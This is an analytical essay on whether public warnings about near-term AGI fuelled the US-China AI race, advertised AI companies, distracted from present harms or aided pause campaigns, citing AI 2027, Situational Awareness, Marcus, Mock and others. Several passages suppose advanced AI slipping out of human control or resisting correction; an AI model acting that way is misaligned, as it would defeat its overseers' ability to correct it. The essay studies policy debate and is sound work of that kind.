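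His reason was that governments often copy their peers instead of calculating what would make them strongest. China, for instance, has not tried to make its citizens smarter through gene editing, though some Americans expected it to. When He Jiankui created the first gene-edited babies and ethicists abroad protested, China sent him to prison. Hanania would have preferred American companies to improve their security quietly, without announcing a race. This is one of the better arguments for reticence, and it can be tested. If it is right, Chinese leaders should have begun to talk about racing to AGI after American leaders did.

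Chinese readers heard about both *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026) draws on more than 60 articles and posts from mainland China about four Western essays. Thirteen covered *Situational Awareness*, some of them a year late and prompted by the profits of Aschenbrenner's fund. More than twenty covered *AI 2027*, which probably reached over a million readers, compared with hundreds of thousands for *Situational Awareness*. The articles name the works they summarise, so they are as good evidence as a citation. About 85% of the articles took no position.

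Across all four essays, only 43% of these summaries mentioned competition between the United States and China, though 60% of the summaries of *AI 2027* did. One widely shared summary of that scenario, which the state-owned outlet The Paper republished, removed every reference to China from the timeline. Writers and editors probably censored themselves, since both works remain freely available in China.

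Readers of the expurgated versions learned that superintelligence might come soon and that its makers might lose control of it, but heard little about a contest between nations. Karnofsky had feared nearly the reverse. Other readers went to the original. A discussion of *AI 2027* on the question-and-answer site Zhihu drew nearly 200,000 views. Several people there complained that the scenario was hostile to China, and some suspected that it was meant to influence American policy. A reader who sees it that way might conclude that the Americans are racing, which in Grace's middle band is a reason to race too.

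Evidence about Chinese officials is much weaker. No state media in the collection picked up *Situational Awareness*, and The Paper's interest in *AI 2027* is little evidence of what the leadership thinks. Official plans are a better guide. Transformer found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in China's AI+ Initiative, its main national strategy, which aims to spread AI through industry. The five-year plan of March 2026 only promises to "explore development paths" for general AI. The government had also not tried to gather the country's computing power in one place, as a state programme to build AGI would require.

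Up to the spring of 2026, Hanania's prediction had not come true, although American officials had been talking about a race for years. China might still have a secret programme, or might copy the Americans later. But the physicist Steve Hsu, who had long warned of China's technological strength, reported after meetings there in 2024 that nobody was interested in an AI race. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in a reply that Obsolete reprinted, summarised this as Chinese officials and investors being quietly confident that they could catch up a few years after any American breakthrough.

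Gwern concluded that if only one country is racing, it will probably win, but its success will then show everyone else that AGI can be built and give them an urgent reason to build their own. A working system would convince Beijing far more quickly than a forecast could. On this view, forecasters could do little to push China into the race compared with the companies building the systems.

Race language did some harm in China, but the example concerns the American government's words, not the safety community's. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the government's Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant said in one session that the plan's opening line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Transformer got this from Sacks, so it is second-hand, though it describes a specific occasion.

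### Money that was coming anyway

The other possible harm is that open talk of AGI attracted investment. But that investment has other possible causes, which are large and well dated. OpenAI had shown with GPT-3 in 2020 that a much bigger model could do much more. ChatGPT then showed that the public would use such models and pay for them. Microsoft has invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, and made its largest commitment in January 2023, seventeen months before *Situational Awareness*. Companies raising money also had their own incentive to promote what they could build with it.

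Aschenbrenner's forecast drew on the same scaling results. Sholto Douglas, a friend of his who works at Anthropic, told Fortune that the essay had crystallised what many researchers already felt. An AI governance expert told the magazine that it was a well-packaged version of the "common wisdom" inside the leading companies. The companies placing the largest orders for chips therefore learned nothing from it, though the packaging could still have mattered a great deal to investors who didn't know any researchers.

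One former strategist in the effective altruism community thought that Aschenbrenner's fund itself mattered morally, because at its size he was "meaningfully providing capital". By October 2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion, well under one per cent of the hundreds of billions that American companies were spending on data centres. It also buys shares on the stock market, mostly from other investors, which gives the companies no new money directly. A higher share price does help them raise money, though.

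There is one account of Aschenbrenner influencing how others invested. When the release of DeepSeek's R1 model sent technology shares tumbling in January 2025, his fund bought. Graham Duncan, who had invested in the fund and advises it, told Fortune that a major technology fund had reportedly held on to its shares after an analyst said, "Leopold says it's fine." Duncan has an interest in telling this story, and even if it is accurate, it shows only that one fund did not sell during a panic from which the market soon recovered.

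If neither work had appeared, the chip controls, ChatGPT and most of the data centres would still exist. Altman would still have predicted superintelligence in a few thousand days, and company lobbyists would still have invoked China. The commission would very likely have recommended a large AI programme of some kind, but it might not have put AGI at the top of its list. That is the most plausible difference *Situational Awareness* made, though Kuiken could have heard about AGI from the companies anyway.

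Without *AI 2027*, the race would have gone at about the same speed, but the public would have lacked its best-known story about how a race ends badly. Critics who blame "the essays" for acceleration should distinguish *AI 2027* from *Situational Awareness*, since Aschenbrenner told readers to win the race and Kokotajlo's team told them to slow down.

It is much harder to explain the race without the community's earlier work. In 2021, when people in the community mostly still avoided talking publicly about near-term AGI, alarm at OpenAI's rapid progress led some of its researchers to leave and found Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's strongest competitors. Concern about AGI thus sped up the race in at least one documented case, without any public campaign.

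### Restraint in the autumn of 2026

In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke reported in December that Trump had said, without giving details, that they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", and that the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". According to Voice of America, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

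Promises like these could matter in Grace's middle band, where each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. But a promise changes that expectation only if the other side believes it, and neither government has offered any way to check its promises. As recently as October, Trump had been resisting a slowdown for fear of China.

The companies were more specific. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It also paused general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and decided to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. The same day, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise those limits only after showing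 adequate safeguards. They added that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

OpenAI's proposal is what one would expect from a company that would hold back if its rivals did. So far OpenAI has not had to give anything up, and the companies do not yet agree on how to measure the limits. OpenAI suggested using a model's skill at predicting text. Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures on that measure, but objected that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Anthropic acted without waiting for its rivals, which is better evidence of restraint, but the step was small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

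It is unclear whether open warnings helped to bring any of this about. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, had urged the American government to prepare to coordinate with its adversaries, and had proposed a congressional committee on AGI and a register of advanced chips. The talks with China resemble the first request, but officials could have reached the same idea on their own.

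Two other explanations fit the dates at least as well. One is a change of advisers. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported in June 2026 that Sacks was stepping back from daily work on AI policy and that Krishnan was preparing to leave. So the adviser who had called imminent AGI a distraction was leaving some months before Trump spoke of joint guardrails. The other is that AI had advanced very fast in the meantime, which officials could see for themselves. In China's case, Matt Sheehan, who studies the country's AI policy, had concluded from a party document of July 2024 that concern about AI safety had already reached the top leaders. *AI 2027* had not been published then, and *Situational Awareness* was a month old.

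Amodei of Anthropic said that no incident had prompted the delay. His September call for a slower pace had drawn on what he saw inside his company. It makes little sense to ask whether public warnings influenced him, because he had been giving them himself.

The open warnings may still deserve some credit. Leaders who promise to keep AI under human control must have heard that humans could lose it, and for most of the past twenty years the people explaining how belonged to the AI safety community. Chinese technology writers had passed that explanation on to a large audience, often without the parts about rivalry. But this is an inference from timing and resemblance, the same kind of evidence that links *Situational Awareness* to the commission. If that evidence is enough to credit *AI 2027* with the guardrails, it is also enough to blame Aschenbrenner for the Manhattan Project proposal.

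## Do warnings that AGI is near serve as advertising for AI companies?

Karnofsky took the prospect of AGI seriously and feared that warnings would draw people towards it. Other critics doubt the prospect, and think that warnings make it look real and so advertise the companies that promise to deliver AGI. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, named this pattern "criti-hype" in his essay "You're Doing It Wrong". *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) summarises the term as criticism that "both needs and feeds on hype".

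Such criticism needs hype because the critic accepts the seller's claims about what a technology can do but expects the results to be terrible. It feeds hype because buyers hear an opponent confirm the sales pitch. For example, after 2016 many commentators claimed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had used Facebook data to swing the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election. In Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt recalled the journalist Joseph Bernstein's point that this alarm helped Facebook, since advertisers would love a machine that could persuade anyone of anything.

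Criti-hype can also distort the law. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), which is about AI products that cannot do what their sellers claim, gives the example of software that supposedly reads emotions. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act focused on mass emotional manipulation, until campaigners drew attention to the harm the software was actually doing.

The term assumes that the seller is exaggerating. If the seller's claim is true, a critic who repeats it is simply giving a warning, even if the seller welcomes it.

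### The critics' case

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. It cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the ethical problems of large language models by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and others. Bender said the letter seemed to feed the hype while claiming to point out dangers (Fortune, 2023). In a joint statement, she, Gebru and two co-authors agreed with some of the letter's recommendations but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them (Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*).

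*Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, attributes the harms of "so-called AI" to the people and corporations that deploy it. Its four signatories wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters that the letter's story about AI benefited supporters of the Future of Life Institute, which received much of its money from Elon Musk's foundation (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

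Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna extended the argument to extinction warnings in general. Their Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm*, listed wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography as the real threat. According to Horgan's *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, Bender and Hanna's book, *The AI Con*, treats "doom" as an especially clever type of hype. A story about machines that might kill everyone implies that the machines are extraordinarily powerful and that the public must trust their makers to keep it safe. Horgan compared this to a protection racket.

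Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, told Nonprofit Quarterly that AI is "more of a marketing term than a scientific term". She has also argued that describing AI as almost supernaturally dangerous makes people feel powerless. That feeling suits companies that offer to manage the danger.

Critics disagree about whether the people giving the warnings believe them. Weiss-Blatt wrote of OpenAI that "the paranoia is the marketing". Part of her evidence was a remark Sam Altman made in 2016 about keeping guns, gold and gas masks in case of disaster, including an attack by AI. But OpenAI had nothing to sell in 2016, so the remark is better evidence of worry than of marketing. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* describes alarm as a good way for men like Musk to stay in the news, but says they might believe their own warnings.

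In their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected AI to matter as much as electricity and to spread as slowly, over decades, because organisations have to reorganise their work around a new technology before it changes much. They thought that people could remain in control during that time, and that drastic policies designed for superintelligence would do harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology. Their argument did not depend on the warnings being advertising.

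### Three accusations

"It's just hype" can mean three things, and each needs different evidence.

| Accusation | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggeration: AI can't do what the warnings assume, and won't soon | Systems keep failing at the tasks that forecasters said they would master | Systems do those tasks, and people with no reason to flatter the companies confirm it |
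| Profit: warnings help AI companies, whether or not they are true | Money, recruits or favourable laws follow warnings and have no better explanation | Money follows products; companies oppose the warnings and the laws based on them |
| Distraction: warnings draw attention away from present harms | People, funders or legislators care less about present harms after hearing about extinction | Concern about both rises together |

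The accusation that a warning benefits AI companies financially is separate from the accusation that it is exaggerated. A warning can be accurate and still raise a company's share price, or be badly exaggerated without earning anyone money. It is therefore unfair to treat evidence for one accusation as proof of the other. Showing that Altman profits from talk of AGI, for example, does not show that AGI is far away.

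### Are the capabilities exaggerated?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the most specific version of this accusation. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, published in March 2026, he reprinted his list of the limits of large language models from the summer of 2025, when many people expected AGI in two or three years. He wrote that the models failed at basic tasks such as telling the time, counting letters and following the rules of chess. He added that they invented facts, reasoned and planned poorly, and could not judge how likely their own beliefs were to be true. He was "hard-pressed to find any domain" in which they acted without human help, and he saw no evidence that they could compete with people in science or technology outside menial work such as completing lines of code. He found it unbelievable that developers would solve all these problems within 24 to 36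 months.

That period does not end until the summer of 2027 at the earliest, so his prediction has not strictly failed. But his claim about autonomy was already out of date when he reprinted it. *AI 157*, a survey of that week's news, reported that METR had measured a time horizon of 14.5 hours, or nearly two working days, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at a 50% success rate. METR's staff called the figure noisy, and one reader thought people were making too much of it. But even a model with a third of that time horizon would be more than "autocomplete for coding".

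The reaction of an unfriendly government is better evidence than company statements and benchmarks, which might make the product look better than it is. Until 2026 the Trump administration roughly shared the critics' view of AI warnings. David Sacks, for example, had spoken of a "doomer industrial complex". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that officials then decided Anthropic's Mythos model threatened national security because it was so good at finding ways to break into computer systems. The National Security Agency began using it to search for weaknesses in Microsoft products, and the White House discussed having the government review new models before release. Platformer's columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but the administration was fighting Anthropic in court at the time and had no reason to advertise its model.

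That same spring, Bender told the BBC that the companies' alarms were "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). But other people had substantiated the claim in at least one case, Mythos.

Some of Marcus's items concern reliability and are compatible with these results. A system may do two days of programming and then miscount the letters in a word, and an unreliable system is dangerous in a hospital or a war however high its average score. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument holds up better than his, because a model's skill in a test does not show how fast companies will reorganise around it. Their argument is less reassuring about hacking, since an attacker does not have to wait for a cautious industry to adopt new methods.

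Marcus is not very far from the people he criticises. He ended by writing that even if society has 10 to 20 years, which would have counted as a short timeline in 2018, "it's not a lot", and that society should work much harder on AI safety.

### Do the companies profit?

Warnings that AGI is near could plausibly work as advertising. An essay in Undark argued that telling the public that AI could end human existence is an effective way for AI scientists to show that their work matters, and that "doomsaying is great marketing". An investor who believes a product could overthrow governments may also conclude that it can do commercially useful work, such as accounting.

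Evidence that the warnings brought in investment is harder to find. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) broke the critics' argument into premises and tested each one. They accepted that investment in generative AI had grown nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. But they found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused this, and thought a simpler explanation was that ChatGPT had increased both the investment and the fear. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so he had a stake in the answer. Still, the dates support their conclusion, since two decades of warnings before ChatGPT had brought no such surge.

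AI companies also pitch investors something different from what doomers warn about. Willison (2025) quotes the writer Cory Doctorow's summary of the pitch: an AI will do your job, your boss will fire you and keep half your salary, and the AI company will get the other half. Doctorow wrote that Morgan Stanley valued this growth story at $13 trillion. The pitch doesn't involve extinction, but it does involve AGI, since AI that can do all cognitive work could in principle replace everyone who does such work. The accusation of advertising therefore fits a bare prediction that AGI is near better than it fits an explanation of how people might lose control of it, because that explanation gives buyers a reason to hesitate.

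The accusation that AGI warnings serve as advertising is strongest when applied to recruitment. Weiss-Blatt asked what could appeal more to "future AI employees and investors" than a machine that might become superintelligent. Alarm about AGI did lead to the founding of Anthropic. But its founders were already AI researchers, and a warning that persuades an engineer to join a safety team helps a company in a different way from one that attracts customers.

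People who warn about AGI can also make money from doing so. Aschenbrenner ran a fund that stood to gain if investors believed him. Weiss-Blatt thought the worst offenders were Yudkowsky and others for whom, she wrote, panic is the product and the source of income. This is a serious charge, but it differs from the claim that warnings advertise AI companies, because donations to a campaign to shut those companies down do not enrich them.

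#### Laws and lobbying

Critics on the left and right make opposite predictions about regulation. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which Swoboda and colleagues summarise, argued that the doomsday story helps companies by weakening calls for regulation and letting a few executives dominate the debate. Sacks called the warnings "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", meaning that established companies wanted rules that would burden smaller competitors. Companies would welcome the warnings in either case, but they would get fewer laws if the editorial was right and lobby for more if Sacks was.

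Most companies have instead lobbied against laws that the warnings inspired. California's bill SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety helped draft, would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic risks and made them liable for some disasters. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did the Andreessen Horowitz campaign that invoked China. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, saying among other things that it could burden the state's AI companies. This opposition shows that the warnings led to proposed regulation that the companies wanted to avoid. It does not refute the claim that the industry benefits from the warnings, because companies that saw them as free advertising might still oppose an expensive bill.

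Swoboda and colleagues also mention that in July 2024 whistleblowers complained to American financial regulators that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees telling officials about safety risks. If employees' warnings had been good for business, OpenAI would have had little reason to suppress them.

Alarm over Mythos also cost Anthropic sales. The company wanted to expand access to the model from about 50 companies to 120, but the White House opposed this for security reasons. Within days, Google, Microsoft and Musk's xAI had agreed to give the government early access to their models. But the computer scientist Cal Newport has treated Anthropic's frightening publications as marketing, according to West Coast Stat Views' *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026). In June he criticized "When A.I. Builds Itself", in which Anthropic suggested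 that AI might soon design its own successors. A company can gain prestige when its models seem dangerous and also lose customers because of the rules that follow. Nobody has weighed these effects against each other, so the claim that companies profit on balance remains unproved.

### Did the warnings whet the Pentagon's appetite?

Marcus's essay made a more serious allegation than that the warnings give AI companies free publicity. He built on an essay Casey Mock published on 2 March 2026, which New Savanna's *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda* (2026) quotes at length.

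*Let's Be Evil* (Hanna, Muldowney and Bender, 2026) recounts a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful use" of its models, and Anthropic refused because it was worried about mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

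Mock compared Hegseth to a six-year-old who is driven past a McDonald's after seeing its advertisement in every commercial break. Mock argued that the AI safety community had insisted for years that AI was the most consequential technology in history and that whoever controlled it would control the future. By accepting this, in Mock's view, policymakers and journalists gave up the argument for governing AI like any other technology. As a result, an impulsive official wanted what had been advertised to him. Mock thought the community had failed to foresee this because it imagines that people in power respond sensibly to careful arguments.

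Marcus wrote that doomers gave the companies free publicity by claiming that language models would soon change the world, and convinced the White House that the models were critical to the nation's survival. Their claims had this effect because they were nominally independent of the companies and had influence in Washington. In his account, the companies grew rich on a promise they had not kept, and governments "have taken it by force". He warned that officials would then use unreliable systems in war, where errors could kill thousands or millions of people.

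Mock's argument is partly persuasive. "Whoever controls this controls the future" is an invitation to take control, and some people in the community said it in almost those words. Mock is also right that relying on wise officials makes a plan fragile, and Aschenbrenner's plan relied on them heavily.

But this argument holds only if Hegseth wanted the models because he believed the doomers, and the administration he served, from Vance to its AI advisers, had spent a year dismissing them. The Pentagon was already a customer, and it could want software without restrictions whether or not it believed in superintelligence. Hegseth also tried to drive the company out of government business rather than take the models by force. On 26 March a judge temporarily blocked the government's measures, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #162*.

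The safety community had in fact considered the danger of bad governments. Platformer's *The authoritarian AI crisis has arrived* reports that safety researchers had long worried that a government would use AI for domestic surveillance and autonomous killing. One of the two main fears in Kokotajlo's essay on secrecy was that a few people would seize power. Kokotajlo's forecasting record from 2021 also contradicts Mock's claim that doomers' predictions have been wrong "nearly without exception."

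### Do the warnings distract from present harms?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others saw headlines about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

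The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which participants in every group rated as more likely than extinction. The only sign of distraction was in the second experiment, where the extinction headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and the effect disappeared in the third experiment, which had more participants.

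This result is good evidence about individuals, but the critics were mostly talking about institutions. Participants rated each harm separately, so they could rate both highly, whereas a legislator with time for only one AI bill has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that the result weighs against simple distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

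In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), Olle Häggström, a mathematician who sympathises mainly with the safety side, explained why warnings about AGI could either reduce or increase the attention paid to AI ethics. If total attention is fixed, AI ethics loses whatever AI safety gains, but warnings may also increase the total. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI ethics gets 60% of the attention paid to AI's dangers. If warnings double the total and cut its share to 40%, it still gets a third more attention than before.

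A forum writer who works in AI governance looked for such effects after the wave of warnings in spring 2023:

- **Grants.** In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year.
- **Policy.** President Biden's order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as safety tests.
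- **Searches.** Google searches for most critics and present harms held steady or rose. Searches for copyright tended to be lower when interest in extinction was higher, but the writer's method could not establish that one caused the other.
- **Diplomacy.** Three of the four discussions of risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit dealt with subjects related to extinction.

The summit is the best support for the critics' claim that concern about future harms distracts from present ones, although its organisers had said they were concentrating on dangers that need international agreement. Mock had also cited California's SB 1047 as an example of putting theoretical harms before real ones. Newsom vetoed that bill and signed several others on present problems such as deepfakes, so in that year, at least, concern about future harms did not stop the state from legislating on present ones.

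All this evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, so it does not rule out a slower effect, such as students choosing AI safety over work on discrimination, or journalists losing interest in wrongful arrests. There is also some reason to doubt that extinction warnings can monopolise attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) concluded that these warnings had not mobilised the public for long, and that people worry more when they hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health.

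### What an accusation of hype leaves unanswered

Many people who warn that AGI is near want AI development to stop. In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, which suggests he was not trying to promote AI companies. A critic can answer that his intentions do not matter, since a listener may remember only that AI is powerful. Karnofsky had raised this worry earlier. It is a reason to explain the danger better, but it does not show that the danger is imaginary.

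Häggström thought that whether the risk is real matters more than whether it is a distraction. If extinction from AI is a ghost story, as the critic Meredith Whittaker called it, even a little attention to it is wasted, but if the risk is real, telling people to stop discussing it is reckless. He complained that AI ethicists seldom explain where the arguments for the risk go wrong. Some of their reasons do address those arguments, including Marcus's list and the case for slow adoption, and these deserve an answer on the merits. The observation that Altman benefits from such warnings does not bear on whether a highly capable system would resist correction.

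Some of the AI industry's opponents are also tired of the word "hype." In *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, Blix acknowledged that there is plenty of hype but argued that calling things hype, or calling doomerism advertising, "falls woefully short" while an AI job crisis is unfolding. If AI can already put people out of work, critics who keep insisting that it does nothing are also reassuring the public.

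One forum commenter believed that AGI was imminent and could cause extinction, and that people should therefore stop building it, but found that policymakers and funders ignored the call to stop. The person they were arguing with did not deny that AGI might be near, but objected to making policy on Sam Altman's word. That person wanted officials to weigh research from across the field and divide their effort between present and future risks accordingly.

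## Does saying that AGI is near help campaigns for a pause?

Since March 2023, campaigners who want to stop companies from building AGI have gathered signatures, marched, briefed politicians and gone on hunger strike. They now call for a slowdown, and many also talk openly about when AGI might arrive, but they disagree about how much the date should matter. Saying that AGI is near gives a reason to start a campaign this year, but if the year then passes uneventfully, opponents can say that the whole campaign was a mistake.

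### What the campaigners said about timing

The Future of Life Institute published its call for a six-month pause on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) quoted OpenAI's statement from a month earlier that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and answered, "That point is now." The letter gave no year for AGI. Nine days later, the institute's staff were more explicit in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). They assumed that AGI was possible "and sooner than many expected" but admitted that they might be wrong. They told readers who thought AGI was hype that current systems were growing more powerful anyway and that nobody knew the upper limit.

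They also conceded that the work they wanted would take longer than six months. No company paused, and by 2026 a ban on training models stronger than GPT-4 would have covered nearly every major new model.

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in TIME a week after the letter, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide shutdown. He argued that people were badly unprepared, with progress in AI running far ahead of progress in alignment. He also argued that alignment had to succeed on the first serious attempt because nobody would survive to learn from a failure. In a forum discussion of the article, one reader was pleased that it had come up at a White House press briefing. Another was alarmed that a prominent member of the community wanted governments to commit in advance to military strikes, even against nuclear powers.

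In early May, a campaigner wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that "AGI is basically here" and that people might have only "a matter of months" to impose strict global limits on computing power and data. The campaigner argued that the model after GPT-4, combined with planning software and reckless users, could produce its own successor within weeks. The post asked readers to drop everything else, consider civil disobedience, and aim for an outcry from more than 100 million people. More than three years later, there are no such limits and people are still in charge, so the estimate of months was wrong, although AI is now helping to build its successors, as Dario Amodei has said.

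Campaigners have since relied less on dates.

| Campaign | Demand | Reason for urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | At least six months without training anything stronger than GPT-4 | Companies are racing, and AGI may come sooner than many expected |
| Yudkowsky in TIME, March 2023 | A worldwide shutdown | There is no plan for controlling AGI |
| Forum post, May 2023 | Strict global limits on computing power and data | Perhaps only months remain |
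| PauseAI, from May 2023 | A pause until developers can prove that AI is safe and people can keep it under democratic control | Experts warn of extinction, and progress is astonishingly fast |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's book, September 2025 | An enforced global ban on advanced AI | Everyone dies if anyone builds it |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A prohibition until scientists agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | No date given |

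MIRI kept most of its research private in 2018, but by 2024 it was putting public communication ahead of research. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares then titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is a conditional, so a year in which nobody builds superintelligence cannot refute it. Nick Bostrom's paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* describes their demand as a global ban that also covers the necessary computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asked for a pause measured in months, while its October 2025 statement calls for a prohibition that ends when two conditions are met.

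### What a near date does for a campaign

Saying that AGI is near helps campaigners show why a pause should begin now. The value of a pause depends on its timing, and Bostrom found that under many assumptions the best strategy was to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warned that badly run pauses could do more harm than good. On this view, a campaign that succeeded ten years too early would have used up its political support before there was a dangerous system to study. Against this, Connor Leahy, who runs Conjecture, argues that people can react to exponential growth only too early or too late.

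A near date for AGI also justifies personal sacrifice. Joep Meindertsma, who ran a Dutch software company, had read about AI safety for several years before he decided to spend most of his time on it, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking. He put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 because he could no longer ignore the danger, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. The group's first action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. The campaigner who thought that only months remained asked people giving to charity to consider selling a large part of their assets, a request that someone who expected AGI in 2060 could hardly make.

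In September 2025 protesters went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London. A hunger strike makes sense only if the striker thinks a decision is due within weeks. But one of the London strikers asked Google DeepMind to promise to stop releasing stronger models if its rivals also stopped, a demand that did not depend on any forecast of when AGI would arrive.

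Finally, volunteers who say AGI is near can quote people with more authority than they have. Soon after PauseAI began, Meindertsma did this in an article with Otto Barten, director of the Existential Risk Observatory, which informs the public about such risks. They cited the warning about extinction signed by hundreds of scientists and executives, and noted that the United Nations Secretary-General and the British prime minister had repeated the concern. They then suggested that AI might already be close to human level. A volunteer who makes that claim is harder to dismiss as a crank if they can add that the head of OpenAI agrees.

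Campaigners have also asked employees of AI companies to supply this authority. Bagiński and Buteau (2025), in *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, argued that many safety researchers join the companies while privately preferring a ban on AGI, and that they should say so publicly. Employees have since gone part of the way. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Drake Thomas of Anthropic signed an open letter on pacing the frontier and said its existence gave him hope. Thomas thought it was probably close to the best letter possible at that level of consensus. Mowshowitz compared the signatories to children asking to wait at least until tomorrow before ordering more presents.

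On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported. The groups rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

These warnings may carry more weight in court than with voters. Voters have to decide whether a warning from Altman or Amodei is right, but a plaintiff can use the same statement to show what the company believed when it carried on. A company that dismissed the warning as exaggerated would be contradicting its own chief executive. Warning that the harm is near may also help, because judges are generally reluctant to forbid conduct over a harm that might be decades away. The case is only a few weeks old, so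 there is little evidence yet of whether the tactic works.

### The argument that needs no date

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people who had expected a big step towards AGI. David Sacks said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and Krishnan made his remark about imminent AGI being a distraction. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces interviews, conducted afterwards, with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety. Most said that they now expected AGI slightly later. Jeffrey Ladish, an AI researcher, was relieved ("Thank God we have more time"). Daniel Kokotajlo called the officials' posts "deranged and/or dishonest".

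Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who endorsed the 2024 letter on the right to warn, said in an interview that the case "isn't about imminence". He has long illustrated the point by imagining that aliens send a message saying they will arrive in 50 years and humanity should get ready. He argues that people would start preparing, rather than reply that 50 years is a long time, because they would have no idea how to deal with beings more intelligent than themselves. Helen Toner similarly thought that if AGI were possible within 30 years, "a lot of people" should already be working on the problem.

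Sacks and Krishnan's criticism does not weaken this argument. GPT-5 may have shown that AGI was further off than some people thought, but it did not provide a method for controlling AGI.

But Russell's argument supports some demands better than others. Suppose researchers need a certain number of years to learn how to control AGI. The figures below are invented.

| Years needed to learn control | If AGI comes in 3 years | If AGI comes in 30 years |
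|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough time | Enough time |
| 10 | 7 years short | Enough time |
| 100 | 97 years short | 70 years short |

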